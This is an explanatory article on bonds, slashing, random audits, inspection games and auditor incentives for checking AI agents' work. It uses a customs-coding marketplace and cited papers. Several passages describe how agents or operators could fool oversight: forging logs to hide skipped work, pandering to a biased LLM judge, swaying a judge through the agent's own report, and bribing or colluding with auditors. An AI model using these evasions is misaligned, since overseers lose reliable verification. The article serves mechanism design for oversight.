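Settlement must also stay open long enough for an appeal. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) describes a settlement system for agents' work in which every decision is provisional at first. In its worked example, either party can appeal within 24 hours, which sends the case back for checking with any new evidence.

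Who decides an appeal matters as much as how long the appeal window is. In *Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026), validators slashed because of a statistical test can appeal, and the validators who were not slashed decide the appeal by majority vote. A marketplace that hears appeals against its own inspectors has less reason to find mistakes, particularly if it must pay for them. *Law Enforcement with Compensation Statutes for Legal Error* finds that compensating wrongly punished people makes offending less attractive, but the cost can discourage the enforcer from uncovering its own errors. Compensation may therefore increase or reduce deterrence, depending on which effect is stronger.

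### Partial slashing

Taking only part of the bond is no easier on honest operators if the reduction is equal for everyone, because only the forfeited part deters, so the bond must be larger to compensate. If the forfeited part has to be $625 and the marketplace takes half of each bond, operators must post $1,250.

Partial slashing works better if the penalty depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose an audit can end in a conclusive finding, such as a log with no queries, or a doubtful one, such as a few odd codes. Guessed lists lead to conclusive findings 70 percent of the time and doubtful ones 20 percent of the time. For honest lists, the figures are 1 percent and 9 percent. Counting both kinds of finding, d is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so taking the whole bond after every adverse finding leaves no usable range.

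| Share of bond taken after a doubtful finding | Lowest bond that deters guessing | Highest bond honest operators can bear |
|---|---|---|
| All | $625 | $500 |
| A quarter | $697 | $755 |
| None | $725 | $909 |

Ignoring doubtful findings gives the widest range. Taking a quarter of the bond mainly helps operators that can raise $700 but not $725, so graded penalties seem hardly worthwhile in this example. Graded penalties matter more when violations differ in size. In the *RAILS* example, a coding agent fixes a bug but adds a software library without permission. Removing the library would cost the client about $200, so the system withholds that much of the $1,500 fee and keeps the agent's $500 deposit on hold.

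Ethereum has graded penalties by the number of offenders. According to *Is Ethereum Proof of Stake Sustainable?* (2023), a validator that broke the signing rules first lost 1/32 of its deposit, and lost more if many others were slashed at the same time. The reasoning is that many simultaneous offences suggest collusion, whereas a single one may be an accident. The same rule could be harsh on AI agents. A faulty update to one widely used model could make hundreds of honest operators fail on the same day, and each would pay the higher penalty intended for collusion.

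### When the agent can influence the finding

Error rates also depend on what the operator does. An operator might spend $10 per job on making its log look as though the agent had queried the database, which lowers the chance that an audit catches the guessing from 90 to 30 percent. With a $600 bond, one audit in ten and f at 0.02, open guessing no longer pays, but concealed guessing brings in $22 per job on average. Deterring it would take a bond of about $1,430, far more than an honest operator can bear. The bond itself creates the incentive to conceal, since with a bond below about $167, concealment would cost the operator more than it saved. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) similarly concludes that, for AI systems in general, fines make concealed cheating more attractive relative to open cheating, and false positives make honest work pay less.

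An agent may not need to forge anything if the evaluator reads its account of the work. In the *RAILS* example, the coding agent reports that it has resolved the issue with "no breaking changes", and a language model acting as judge passes the work based on this claim. A rule-based check finds a forbidden library, and the system gives no weight to the judge's verdict because the verdict relied on the agent's report. This safeguard works only if judges truthfully declare what they relied on.

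Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, measures how much damage this kind of influence does. The paper is about paid advice. Suppose an importer asks an agent which customs broker to hire, and later pays the agent up to $1 depending on an evaluator's verdict on the advice. The advice should influence the importer's choice, but it shouldn't influence the verdict in any other way. Della Penna compares the actual verdict with a reference verdict, one from a process that the agent's report cannot affect except through the importer's choice. Four quantities matter:

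- The truthful margin m is the least by which honest advice earns more than dishonest advice when the reference verdict sets the payment.
- The outside interest D is the most the agent can gain elsewhere by steering the decision, such as a $5 commission from a broker.
- The label sensitivity L is the most that the verdict can change the payment, here $1. ("Label" is the paper's word for the verdict.)
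- The leakage ε is the largest gap between the probability that the evaluator reaches a given verdict and the probability that the reference process would. If the reference process approves some advice half the time and the evaluator approves it 70 percent of the time, the leakage is at least 0.2.

Honest advice is the agent's best choice if

m > D + 2Lε.

The factor of two appears because the evaluator may treat honest advice too harshly and dishonest advice too leniently, and each error can shift the average payment by up to Lε.

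### Why larger stakes cannot fix a captured evaluator

Multiplying all payments by c multiplies the truthful margin and the harm from leakage equally, but leaves the outside interest unchanged. The condition becomes

c(m − 2Lε) > D.

If m is greater than 2Lε, a large enough c will outweigh any fixed outside interest. If m is smaller, raising c does not help, because the reward for pleasing the evaluator grows as fast as the reward for honesty.

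Della Penna shows with an example that this can happen. In a customs version of it, an agent has to say whether a product belongs under a low-duty or a high-duty code. The evidence is evenly balanced, and the agent earns $100 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict. An honest report of 50 percent counts as "high duty". If the evaluator chooses "low duty" 70 percent of the time, whatever the agent writes, an honest agent earns $30 on average and one that panders to the evaluator earns $70. With $1,000 at stake, pandering brings in an extra $400 instead of $40. The agent only has to know the evaluator's bias to do this, without manipulating the evaluator.

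The condition guarantees honesty when it holds, but agents may still be honest when it fails, since a particular evaluator's errors might favour nobody. The guarantee also requires the outside interest to stay fixed, which it won't if, say, the broker's commission grows with the importer's budget.

### Settling some cases independently

The importer can reduce leakage by basing the payment on the reference verdict with a probability p fixed in advance, and on the usual evaluator's verdict otherwise. The agent can then influence the payment only in the remaining cases, so the leakage falls to (1 − p)ε. If the usual evaluator costs $1 per case and an independent inspector costs $50, having the inspector settle 40 percent of cases costs $20.60 per case on average.

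Della Penna treats stakes and audits separately. Putting the reduced leakage into the condition for larger stakes gives a combined condition, which is an inference from those two results and not a theorem in the paper:

c(m − 2L(1 − p)ε) > D.

Suppose the margin is 0.3, L is 1, ε is 0.2 and D is 5.

| Share settled independently | Remaining leakage | Payments must grow by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
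| 0 | 0.20 | no factor is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | no factor is enough |
| 0.30 | 0.14 | 250 |
| 0.40 | 0.12 | 83 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 17 |

No stake guarantees honest advice without independent settlement, because leakage costs 0.4 and the margin is only 0.3. Settling every case independently also fails unless stakes are larger, since a margin of $0.30 cannot outweigh a $5 commission. Because neither works alone, the two are stronger complements than in the base case. Once more than a quarter of cases go to the independent process, they also become substitutes. For example, raising that share from 40 to 50 percent lets the importer cut the stake multiplier from 83 to 50.

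Here, unlike in the base case, raising the stakes cannot make up for a rate of independent settlement below one in four. Della Penna therefore calls integrity a "threshold good." An importer that pays to have 20 percent of cases settled independently gets no guarantee.

Besides using independent settlement, the importer could reduce leakage by keeping the agent's report away from the evaluator. Asking the same language model again in a separate prompt doesn't make it independent, though, since models share biases across prompts and tend to favour their own writing. Tests can establish a minimum for leakage but not a maximum. Della Penna therefore suggests adding noise to the evaluation so that no report can change the probability of any verdict by more than a set factor. With a factor of 1.1, the agent's influence would account for a leakage of at most 0.09, and larger stakes could work without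 any independent settlement. But the noise would also reduce the truthful margin, and the limit doesn't cover the evaluator's own bias.

### Why audits must be unpredictable

Leakage falls to (1 − p)ε only if the choice of cases does not depend on the report or the circumstances. Suppose the importer settles 40 percent of cases independently but always picks the largest contracts. Leakage on the smaller contracts is still 0.2, and no stake guarantees honest advice on them.

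The same goes for ordinary audits. Suppose the marketplace inspects 18 percent of one half of the jobs and 2 percent of the other half, and operators can tell which half a job is in. The average rate is still one in ten, but with d = 0.9 and f = 0.02, deterring guessing on the rarely inspected half would take a bond of about $2,840, which no honest operator could bear. The marketplace should therefore announce the rate but conceal which jobs it will pick. Della Penna suggests drawing cases with a public source of random numbers or a seed fixed in advance, so that nothing the agent writes can affect its chance of an audit. A marketplace can still inspect suspicious jobs more often, provided that the rate for the least suspicious ones is high enough on its own to deter guessing.

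Della Penna warns that honest verdicts can disagree by chance. Punishing the agent whenever the two verdicts differ would therefore bring back the problem of false positives. For example, if two independent inspectors each approve 98 percent of honest lists, they will disagree about nearly 4 percent of them. Separating manipulation from chance takes repeated comparisons or a reliable record of how each evaluator reached its verdict.

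### From payments to bonds

Della Penna's results concern payments for advice, and they carry over to posted bonds only under four conditions. The verdict must determine the forfeit, so that doubling the bond doubles everything that depends on the verdict. The gain from cheating must not grow with the bond, as it would if a larger bond gave an agent access to larger jobs. The loss must fall on whoever controls the agent's conduct. Honest operators must be able to post the larger bond and still make a profit. This last condition is the hardest to meet because a larger bond only raises an honest operator's costs, whereas larger payments can reward an honest adviser.

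Suppose an automated evaluator judges every customs list and the operator forfeits the whole bond after an adverse verdict. The truthful margin per dollar of bond is d − f, and the $50 gain from guessing replaces the outside interest. If the reference process would condemn 32 percent of guessed lists and 2 percent of honest ones, the margin is 0.3, as before. With ε at 0.2 and 40 percent of lists settled independently, the bond must exceed $833. In the worst case, leakage raises the share of honest lists condemned from 2 to 14 percent. An honest operator would then pay about $125 per job in capital costs and wrongful forfeits to earn a surplus of $10.

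To keep honest operators in the market in that worst case, the marketplace would have to settle about 89 percent of lists independently, rather than slightly more than 25 percent. At 90 percent, a bond between $192 and $200 would work. But the inspections would cost $45 per job, almost as much as guessing saves, so it would probably be cheaper to stop the evaluator from reading the agent's cover note.

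## When auditors choose how often to audit

In the examples so far, the marketplace picks an audit rate and keeps to it. Many auditors instead decide from one budget to the next whether inspections are worth the money, based on how much cheating they expect to find. Operators decide whether to guess based on how often they expect an audit. When each side responds to the other, a larger bond can reduce auditing without changing how much operators guess.

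### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) reports that the earliest versions dealt with arms control, where one country might secretly break a treaty and the other had a limited number of inspections to catch it.

In the customs version, the operator has its agent either guess the codes or look them up, and the auditor either inspects the job or skips it. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. An audit costs the auditor $50 and always reveals the truth, and the auditor earns a reward R, here $250, for each violation it finds. The reward can be a cash bonus or, for a marketplace that does its own auditing, the value of catching a bad list. With the usual bond of $500 and a gain of $50 from guessing, the payoffs are as follows.

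| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent guesses | operator −$450, auditor +$200 | operator +$50, auditor $0 |
| Agent looks up the codes | operator $0, auditor −$50 | operator $0, auditor $0 |

The table leaves out the operator's ordinary surplus and the cost of locking up the bond, which are the same whether or not the agent guesses.

No combination of fixed choices is stable. If agents always guess, the auditor earns $200 per inspection and inspects everything. Guessing then costs operators $450 each time, so the guessing stops. Each inspection then loses the auditor $50, so it stops inspecting, and guessing becomes profitable again.

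The two sides can settle only at rates where neither gains by changing. Let v be the share of jobs on which agents guess. An inspection brings in vR − c on average, which is zero when

v = c/R = 50/250 = 0.2.

Guessing brings in g − pS on average, which is zero when

p = g/S = 50/500 = 0.1.

Agents therefore guess on one job in five, and the auditor inspects one in ten. This is the game's mixed equilibrium, so called because neither side always makes the same choice. The guessing rate could mean that every operator guesses on a fifth of its jobs, or that a fifth of operators always guess.

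The deterrence condition also gives an audit rate of one in ten for a $500 bond, but only by assuming that an operator with nothing to gain either way stays honest. That assumption fails here, because if every operator stayed honest, the auditor would lose money on each inspection and stop inspecting.

### The paradox of penalties

The operator's payoffs determine the audit rate, and the auditor's payoffs determine the violation rate. Changing the bond therefore affects the wrong number.

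| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| Bond doubled to $1,000 | 5% | 20% |
| Gain from guessing halved to $25 | 5% | 20% |
| Cost of an audit halved to $25 | 10% | 10% |
| Auditor's reward doubled to $500 | 10% | 10% |

Doubling the bond makes guessing unprofitable for a while. The auditor then finds fewer violations and cuts back, and agents return to guessing on one job in five. The number of guessed lists that reach importers undetected rises from 18 to 19 per hundred jobs, because the auditor catches half as many. The audit bill falls from $5 to $2.50 per job, but the cost of the bond rises from $5 to $10, which takes an honest operator's whole surplus. This is the clearest case of conflict between the two mechanisms, because the larger bond displaces audits without increasing compliance.

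The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion about crime in 1989, in a paper on what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the fallacy as mistaking a contest with an opponent for one person's decision. Crusoe, alone on his island, can treat the weather as a matter of probability, but a speeding driver faces police who adjust to what drivers do. Becker's analysis avoids the problem by assuming that society sets the probability of conviction and keeps it fixed.

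### How well the paradox holds up

Laboratory experiments confirm only half of this prediction. Agarwal and colleagues summarise inspection-game experiments by Heiko Rauhut and by Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues, in which heavier punishment led to less inspection, but offenders also responded to the penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. The prediction is demanding because an operator at the equilibrium earns the same whether its agent guesses or not, so it has no reason of its own to guess on exactly 20 percent of jobs rather than 15. A real marketplace that doubled its bond might well see some lasting fall in guessing as well as in audits.

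The result also depends on every audit costing the same. Kolokoltsov and colleagues study a version in which each additional audit costs more than the one before, as it would if the marketplace had a few quick inspectors and then had to hire slower ones. The violation rate then depends on the cost of the last audit. Suppose that cost is $50 when the marketplace audits one job in ten and $25 when it audits one in twenty. Doubling the bond still halves the audit rate, but the last audit now costs only $25, so it is worthwhile at a lower violation rate. Violations fall from 20 to 10 percent even though the reward stays at $250.

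Penalties can also influence behavior by supporting social norms. Kolokoltsov and colleagues assume that people feel worse about cheating when few others cheat. In their model, lowering the fine has little effect at first, but past a certain point the norm collapses and violations jump. Restoring the old fine is then not enough to bring the norm back. Software firms may feel little discomfort about skipped lookups, but they do notice when competitors skip them without being penalized. A marketplace that reduces its bonds step by step should therefore not treat the small effect of early cuts as proof that the next cut is safe.

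In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model of the paradox, citizens and inspectors occasionally compare results with someone else in their own group and may copy a more successful strategy, rather than calculating an equilibrium. In very large populations, crime and inspection then rise and fall in an endless cycle. The average crime rate over a cycle is still c/R, whatever the penalty, but a very high penalty makes the swings worse, with almost everyone offending at the peak.

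In smaller populations, chance can end the cycle. If crime falls to zero during a lull, citizens have no offenders left to copy, so it never returns. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, 100,000 times for each combination of settings, starting with half the citizens offending and half the inspectors inspecting. Very high penalties almost always eliminated crime, while moderate ones eliminated it least often. Very light penalties, barely above the gain from the offence, also almost always eliminated crime, because they usually led every inspector to inspect.

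With very few inspectors, the penalty again stopped mattering, and the outcome depended on whether the crime rate started above or below c/R. If it started below, inspectors quickly learned that inspecting was not worthwhile, all of them stopped, and eventually every citizen offended. A market that begins with little cheating and a small audit team would be in the same position.

The simulations show that the paradox does not always hold, but they are weak support for large bonds. Once crime dies out in the model, it stays extinct only because nobody can come up with it again, whereas any operator can work out that guessing saves $50. High penalties also succeed partly because of how the model sets the speed of copying. It divides every payoff difference by the largest one in the game, so a huge penalty makes inspectors very slow to change, and they keep inspecting long after crime has become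 rare. A manager who sees a clean audit report every month would react much faster.

### Fixing the audit rate in advance

The conflict disappears if the marketplace can commit to an audit rate, which means announcing it and keeping to it even when everyone complies. With a $500 bond, a rate of 10.1 percent makes guessing a losing choice for every operator, so guessing stops, and the audits cost $5.05 per job. Without commitment, the marketplace spends $5.00 per job and agents guess on a fifth of the lists, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the commitment itself.

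Audits and bonds are then substitutes again: a marketplace that doubles the bond can halve its audits without any return to guessing.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this result. In its model, people report something about themselves, such as their assets when applying for a benefit, and higher reports bring larger payments. An authority announces how often it will audit each kind of report and penalises anyone it catches lying. The paper drops the convention that people who are indifferent between lying and telling the truth will be honest. When several patterns of behaviour are consistent with the announced rates, it assumes the one that is worst for the authority.

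One of their examples has two equally common types of applicant, low and high. An honest low report pays 1, a high report pays 2, and the penalty for a false high report is 4. If the audit rate is p, a low applicant who lies can expect 2 − 4p, which is more than 1 when p is below one in four. Below that rate every low applicant lies, and above it none do. The authority's worst-case payoff is 0.25 at exactly one in four, but almost 1.875 just above it. No rate is best, because the authority can always save a little more by moving closer to one in four, but its worst-case payoff drops if it gets there. In the customs market, staying just above the threshold is worth about five cents a job.

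Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the authority worse off if it chooses its audit rates well. The same holds for social welfare, which also counts the applicants' payoffs. The proof relies on the same trade-off as Becker's argument, in which the authority can halve the audit rate if the penalty doubles, and so pay for fewer audits.

In their computations with three types of applicant, the best audit rates for the two higher reports fell as the penalty rose, and both the authority's payoff and social welfare increased. The lowest report needed almost no auditing, since nobody gains by claiming to deserve less. When the cost of an audit rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the best audit rates did not visibly change, so the authority paid more. In the inspection game, by contrast, the same 50 percent rise in audit costs would raise violations by 50 percent.

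In some of the computed cases, a committed authority did better by letting some applicants exaggerate than by paying for the audits that would stop them. The same could happen in the customs market. If only one operator in a hundred would ever guess, and a guessed list costs the importer $300, the average harm is $3 per job, while auditing every tenth job to prevent it would cost $5 per job.

The proof that higher penalties cannot hurt applies only to penalties that cost honest people nothing. It assumes that audits never make mistakes, and Das and colleagues leave noisy audits to future work. It also has no equivalent of r, the cost of keeping a bond locked up. A marketplace that set a $5,000 bond because of this result would lose its honest operators, who can bear a bond of at most $1,000.

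Das and colleagues find that an authority that can adjust its audit rates to the overall pattern of reports does no better than one that fixes them before seeing any reports, as long as penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments. The adjusting authority must still announce in advance how it will adjust, so the result does not justify letting a manager decide at the end of the year whether audits were worthwhile.

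That manager may be tempted to cut audits because, in the committed market, they catch nobody and the $5 per job looks like waste, whereas in the uncommitted market the rewards for catching violations exactly cover the cost of auditing. To prevent such cuts, a marketplace could pay a year's audit budget into escrow and have a smart contract hold every bond until a public random draw has decided whether the job goes to an inspector. It could also hand the auditing to someone else. Agarwal and colleagues cite several economic models in which an authority that cannot keep its own promise to audit restores that commitment by hiring a supervisor with separate rewards, although the supervisor may then collude with those it inspects.

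### Paying auditors from forfeited bonds

If the auditor cannot commit to an audit rate, the marketplace can tie its reward to the bond. Suppose the auditor receives half of each bond forfeited because of its audits. With a $500 bond, the reward is $250, so the audit rate is 10 percent and the violation rate is 20 percent, as before. Doubling the bond to $1,000 also doubles the reward to $500. The audit rate still falls to 5 percent, but the violation rate now falls to 10 percent, because the larger reward makes auditing worthwhile even when violations are rarer.

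Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a game with this feature, in which the inspector keeps the fine and also suffers a loss equal to the violator's profit whenever a violation goes undetected. If l is that profit, F the fine and λ the chance that an inspection catches a violator, the violation rate is c/(λ(l + F)), which falls as the fine rises. With accurate inspections and the customs figures, the violation rate is 9.1 percent for a $500 fine and 4.8 percent for a $1,000 fine. The paradox of penalties therefore holds when the auditor's reward is fixed but disappears when the reward grows with the penalty, as it does when the auditor keeps the fine.

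This remedy can reduce guessing only so far. With bonds limited to $1,000, an auditor who keeps half of each forfeit will tolerate guessing on 10 percent of jobs, and one who keeps all of it will tolerate 5 percent. For an auditor who keeps the whole forfeit, getting down to 1 percent would also require cutting the cost of an audit from $50 to $10.

Mistaken findings are a more serious problem. An auditor paid for every adverse finding also profits from the wrong ones. If audits wrongly condemn 10 percent of honest lists and each finding earns more than $500, the auditor profits on average even from inspecting honest lists, and so will inspect every job, however little cheating there is. Agarwal and colleagues find the same result when they add unreliable verdicts to their model. Above a certain reward, the equilibrium is constant auditing and full compliance, which they consider undesirable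 because audits are costly. In the customs market it would be ruinous, since an honest operator with a $1,000 bond would lose an average of $100 per job to wrongful forfeits. Rewards should therefore depend on findings that survive an appeal.

An auditor who keeps the rewards also should not set the audit rate. Suppose the reward is $250, the bond is $500, and the auditor can commit to a rate. Just above 10 percent, no agent guesses and the auditor loses about $5 per job. Just below 10 percent, every agent guesses and the auditor earns about $20 per job. The auditor would choose the lower rate and profit from the violations. Agarwal and colleagues point to work by the economist Luciano Andreozzi, whose 2004 paper "Rewarding policemen increases crime" shows that rewards for inspectors can change violation rates in unexpected directions. The marketplace can avoid this problem by setting the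 rate itself and paying the auditor only to carry out the audits.

### The verifier's dilemma

Even a generous reward cannot bring violations down to zero, because an auditor paid only through rewards earns nothing when there are no violations to find. Checking takes effort, so when all of the work is good, those who skip the checks do better than those who make them. Blockchain designers call this the verifier's dilemma. Committing to an audit rate does not fully solve the problem if a hired inspector does the reading. The marketplace can send one list in ten to the inspector, but the inspector can approve it unread, and nobody will notice if there is no cheating in the market.

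A marketplace can respond by planting errors. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the economist David Rahman showed in 2012 that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest even when monitoring is costly and only the monitor knows what it saw. In the customs market, the marketplace would send the inspector some fake lists, filled with guesses and submitted under invented operators' names. Suppose the inspector is paid only $250 for each fake it reports. Reading a list costs $50, so reading is worthwhile if at least one list in five is fake.

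To have ten real lists read for every hundred jobs, the marketplace needs an average of 2.5 fakes, and it pays $6.25 per job in rewards instead of the $5 that honest inspectors would charge. With a reward of $2,500, only one list in fifty has to be fake, and the cost falls to about $5.10 per job. The inspector might still try to collect the rewards by condemning every list without reading it. When one list in five is fake, charging the inspector at least $62.50 for each false accusation makes this unprofitable, but the marketplace then has to check the accusations. The fakes must also look like ordinary work, or the inspector will read only the lists that look suspicious.

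Agarwal and colleagues propose hidden random review as another safeguard for training AI systems. One model answers, a second flags suspected errors, and a more expensive judge examines every flagged answer. The judge also examines a random share of the unflagged answers, chosen only after both models have acted. If the judge finds a mistake that the second model did not flag, both models can be penalised.

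Unlike planted errors, random review can penalise a lazy inspector only when the inspector misses a genuine violation. If nobody cheats, the inspector can safely approve jobs without reading them. Operators may still comply, because the review itself can catch them. With a $500 bond, accurate reviews of slightly more than 10 percent of all jobs would deter guessing even if the inspector did nothing. But the marketplace would then be relying on a committed audit rate again, and the inspector would add nothing.

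### Training a solver and an auditor together

In experiments, Agarwal and colleagues built a version of the inspection game into the training of language models. The penalties were training signals, so no one deposited or forfeited money.

One model, the solver, either writes a Python program for a task or declines. The other, the auditor, sees the program and either writes a short test meant to expose a bug or abstains. Both started as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model. The researchers ran each program against known tests to check whether it worked.

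Their theoretical equilibrium has the same structure as the customs one. Let R be the auditor's reward for a catch, c the cost of an audit and φ the charge for a false alarm. The solver behaves well with probability

(R − c)/(R + φ).

If φ is zero, this is 1 − c/R, or 80 percent with the customs figures. The probability of an audit is Ω/(r_A − r_M), where Ω is the solver's extra reward for a persuasive wrong answer and r_A − r_M is the gap between its rewards for good and bad answers. Ω corresponds to the gain from guessing, and r_A − r_M to the bond. A harsher penalty for the solver therefore reduces auditing and does not improve the solver's behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work on inspection games.

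They do not expect training to settle at this equilibrium, since models that learn gradually may circle around it. They would also prefer a different outcome, in which the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely has to act. No fixed set of rewards can sustain that outcome, so they let the rewards change. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller measured how well the pair performed on separate tasks and chose one of eight reward schemes for the next round. For example, some schemes rewarded the solver more for declining, while others penalised the auditor more for missed bugs or for false alarms. The controller favoured schemes that had worked well recently but kept trying the others.

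The comparison runs used a fixed default scheme, a fixed scheme that based rewards only on whether the outcome was right or wrong, and a solver trained alone. The hallucination rate was the share of all responses in which the solver submitted a program that did not work.

| Training method | Hallucination rate at the end |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
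| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The hallucination rate was 61.9 percent at the start of the run with changing rewards, so only changing the rewards made much difference. That method reduced hallucination by 52 percent relative to the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the rate was 56.75 percent with changing rewards and 84 percent with the fixed right-or-wrong scheme, a relative reduction of 32 percent.

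Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems than the one trained with right-or-wrong rewards. A solver can also reach a low hallucination rate by declining almost every problem. When Agarwal and colleagues gave a solver trained alone a small reward for declining, it declined 97.5 percent of the time and hallucinated in 1 percent of responses. The solver trained with changing rewards was more selective. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 86 percent of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58 percent of all problems. They ran each training method only once, so some of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

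In the run with default rewards, which bears most directly on audits, the auditor was staying silent 99.7 percent of the time partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues explain this as an effect of the inspection game, in which the auditor had less reason to keep checking as the solver improved. That can be only part of the explanation, because about 60 percent of the solver's responses on the separate tasks were still faulty programs when training ended.

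The default rewards suggest a simpler reason. The auditor gained 1 point for exposing a bug, lost 1 for a false alarm and lost 2 for a test that was not valid code. It lost nothing for staying silent about a faulty program and gained 0.05 for staying silent about a good one. An auditor that was not very good at writing tests could therefore score highest by never writing any, however often the solver was wrong.

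## Bonded auditors and collusion

An inspector may fail to report guessed codes because checking is tedious or because the operator has bribed the inspector. An operator whose agent has guessed stands to lose its whole bond once someone reads the log, so it has good reason to offer a bribe. The marketplace can require the inspector to post a bond too, and take it if a second audit reveals a cover-up.

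### What silence is worth

Suppose the inspector has found guessing but has not yet reported it. A report would cost the operator S. If the inspector keeps quiet, a second audit may still expose both of them, with probability q, and the operator then loses S anyway. Silence therefore saves the operator (1 − q)S on average, and that is the most it will pay. An honest report earns the inspector a share φ of the forfeited bond, while taking the bribe puts the inspector's own bond, B, at risk with probability q. The inspector refuses if

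φS + qB > (1 − q)S,

which rearranges to

B > (1 − q − φ)S/q.

Suppose the operator's bond S is $500, the inspector's share φ of a forfeited operator bond is 0.5, and the chance q that collusion is discovered is 0.1. The operator will pay a bribe of up to $450, while an honest report earns the inspector $250. To deter collusion, the inspector's expected loss from forfeiting its own bond must exceed the $200 difference. With a 10% chance of discovery, that bond must be more than $2,000, or four times the operator's.

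If the marketplace doubles the operator's bond, the bribe doubles too, and the inspector's bond has to grow unless second audits become more frequent. The last column of the table gives the cost of preventing bribery when the operator's bond is $500, including $50 for each second audit and 1 percent of the inspector's bond for locking up the money.

| Second-audit rate q | Inspector's bond if S = $500 | Inspector's bond if S = $1,000 | Cost per first audit |
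|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $4,500 | $9,000 | $47.50 |
| 0.10 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $25.00 |
| 0.20 | $750 | $1,500 | $17.50 |
| 0.30 | $333 | $667 | $18.33 |
| 0.50 | none | none | $25.00 |

When one job in ten gets a first audit, repeating about one in five of those audits is cheapest, at $1.75 per job. But a second audit helps only if the second auditor is honest. If operators can bribe half of the second auditors, a second-audit rate of 10% is only as effective as a rate of 5% with honest auditors, and the first auditor's bond has to be $4,500.

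Bribery weakens deterrence but doesn't eliminate it, because the operator still has to pay the bribe. An inspector with no bond accepts any bribe above $250. If the inspector and operator settle on $350, halfway between their limits, an operator caught guessing pays that amount and still has a one-in-ten chance of losing its $500 bond, for an expected loss of $400. With one job in ten audited, the expected penalty per job drops from $50 to $40, and guessing becomes profitable. Raising the operator's bond to $625 would restore deterrence even with corrupt inspectors, so bonding the inspectors is most useful where operators cannot post a larger bond.

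The reward for honest reports also gives inspectors a reason to invent violations. To deter that, the bond B must exceed (1 − q)φS/q, which is $2,250 here. Reducing the inspector's share weakens the incentive to invent violations but strengthens the incentive to stay silent about real ones. The smallest bond that prevents both is about $2,130, with an inspector's share of about 47 percent.

*AgentCity* applies similar reasoning to the human panel that rules on sanctions. The panel members' stakes add up to the value of the mission, so bribing the required two-thirds of the panel should cost 67 to 80 percent of that value. This assumes that a bribed member is certain to lose the stake. If only one bribe in ten were detected, the cost would be about 7 or 8 percent. Slashing a panel member also takes a two-thirds vote, so once two-thirds of the panel has been bribed, those members are unlikely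 to be slashed unless an outside watchdog intervenes.

### EigenAI: cheap checks first, slashing later

The two-stage checks in *EigenAI* show how second audits can work when anyone with the right hardware can reproduce the result exactly. The operator publishes each encrypted request and output with a signed receipt, which opens a challenge period. During this period, a customer or watchdog can ask a few randomly chosen verifiers to rerun the job. This light audit cannot lead directly to slashing.

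If the outputs differ, someone can file a full challenge. A larger committee, weighted by stake, then decrypts the job inside secure hardware and reruns it. If less than two-thirds of the committee confirms the original output, the operator loses its stake, and the challenger and the verifiers receive part of it. Bribing one light auditor achieves little because anyone else can still request a rerun.

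Under the paper's payoff formula, cheating is unprofitable when the chance of a successful challenge exceeds G/(G + S), where G is the gain from cheating. The paper's diagram instead uses G/S, which is the threshold for an operator that keeps its gain after being caught. With the customs figures, the thresholds are 9.1 and 10 percent.

Under the voting rule, a dishonest operator needs two-thirds of the committee to lie for it, but an honest operator can lose its stake if slightly more than one-third lie, and the verifiers profit from the slashing. *EigenAI* assumes that at least two-thirds of the stake is honest during any challenge. If that assumption fails, the participants' last resort is to split the blockchain and penalise the culprits on the new branch, which is a drastic response to an offence as small as $50 of skipped lookups.

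Exact reruns make a false vote easier to expose. In 10,000 test runs on the same type of chip, every output matched, but no outputs matched between two different types of chip. Honest inspectors of customs codes will also sometimes disagree, so a dissenting vote in such cases is poor evidence of corruption.

### TRUST: penalties that depend on reputation

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of auditors to check language models' reasoning. The system splits a chain of reasoning into segments. Programs check calculations, language models check ordinary steps, and human experts check the hardest ones. Auditors first submit a scrambled version of their vote and reveal the actual vote later, so they can't copy each other.

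An auditor earns 6 units for agreeing with the consensus. One that disagrees has a 35 percent chance of losing 8 units if its reputation is perfect, and a 50 percent chance if its reputation is the worst possible. Human auditors in the example err 30 percent of the time. Even with the worst reputation, an honest one earns 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units per segment on average, while one that always votes against the consensus loses 4.

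Lower penalties for auditors with good records reduce what careful auditors lose for an occasional honest mistake. They also make the most trusted auditors cheaper to bribe, since a dishonest vote puts 2.8 units of their stake at risk, compared with 4 for an auditor with no reputation left. A dishonest vote also lowers the auditor's reputation, but with these settings that adds only about 0.4 units in later penalties.

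A lazy auditor can earn more than an honest one. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same system, estimates that 70 to 85 percent of reasoning segments are correct. If the figure is 80 percent and the consensus is always right, an auditor that approves every segment without reading it earns at least 4 units per segment, compared with 3 for an honest expert, and ends up with a better reputation. The researchers propose planting errors of varying difficulty, since a lazy auditor will approve even the obvious ones.

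### SIGIL: a committee that votes on software

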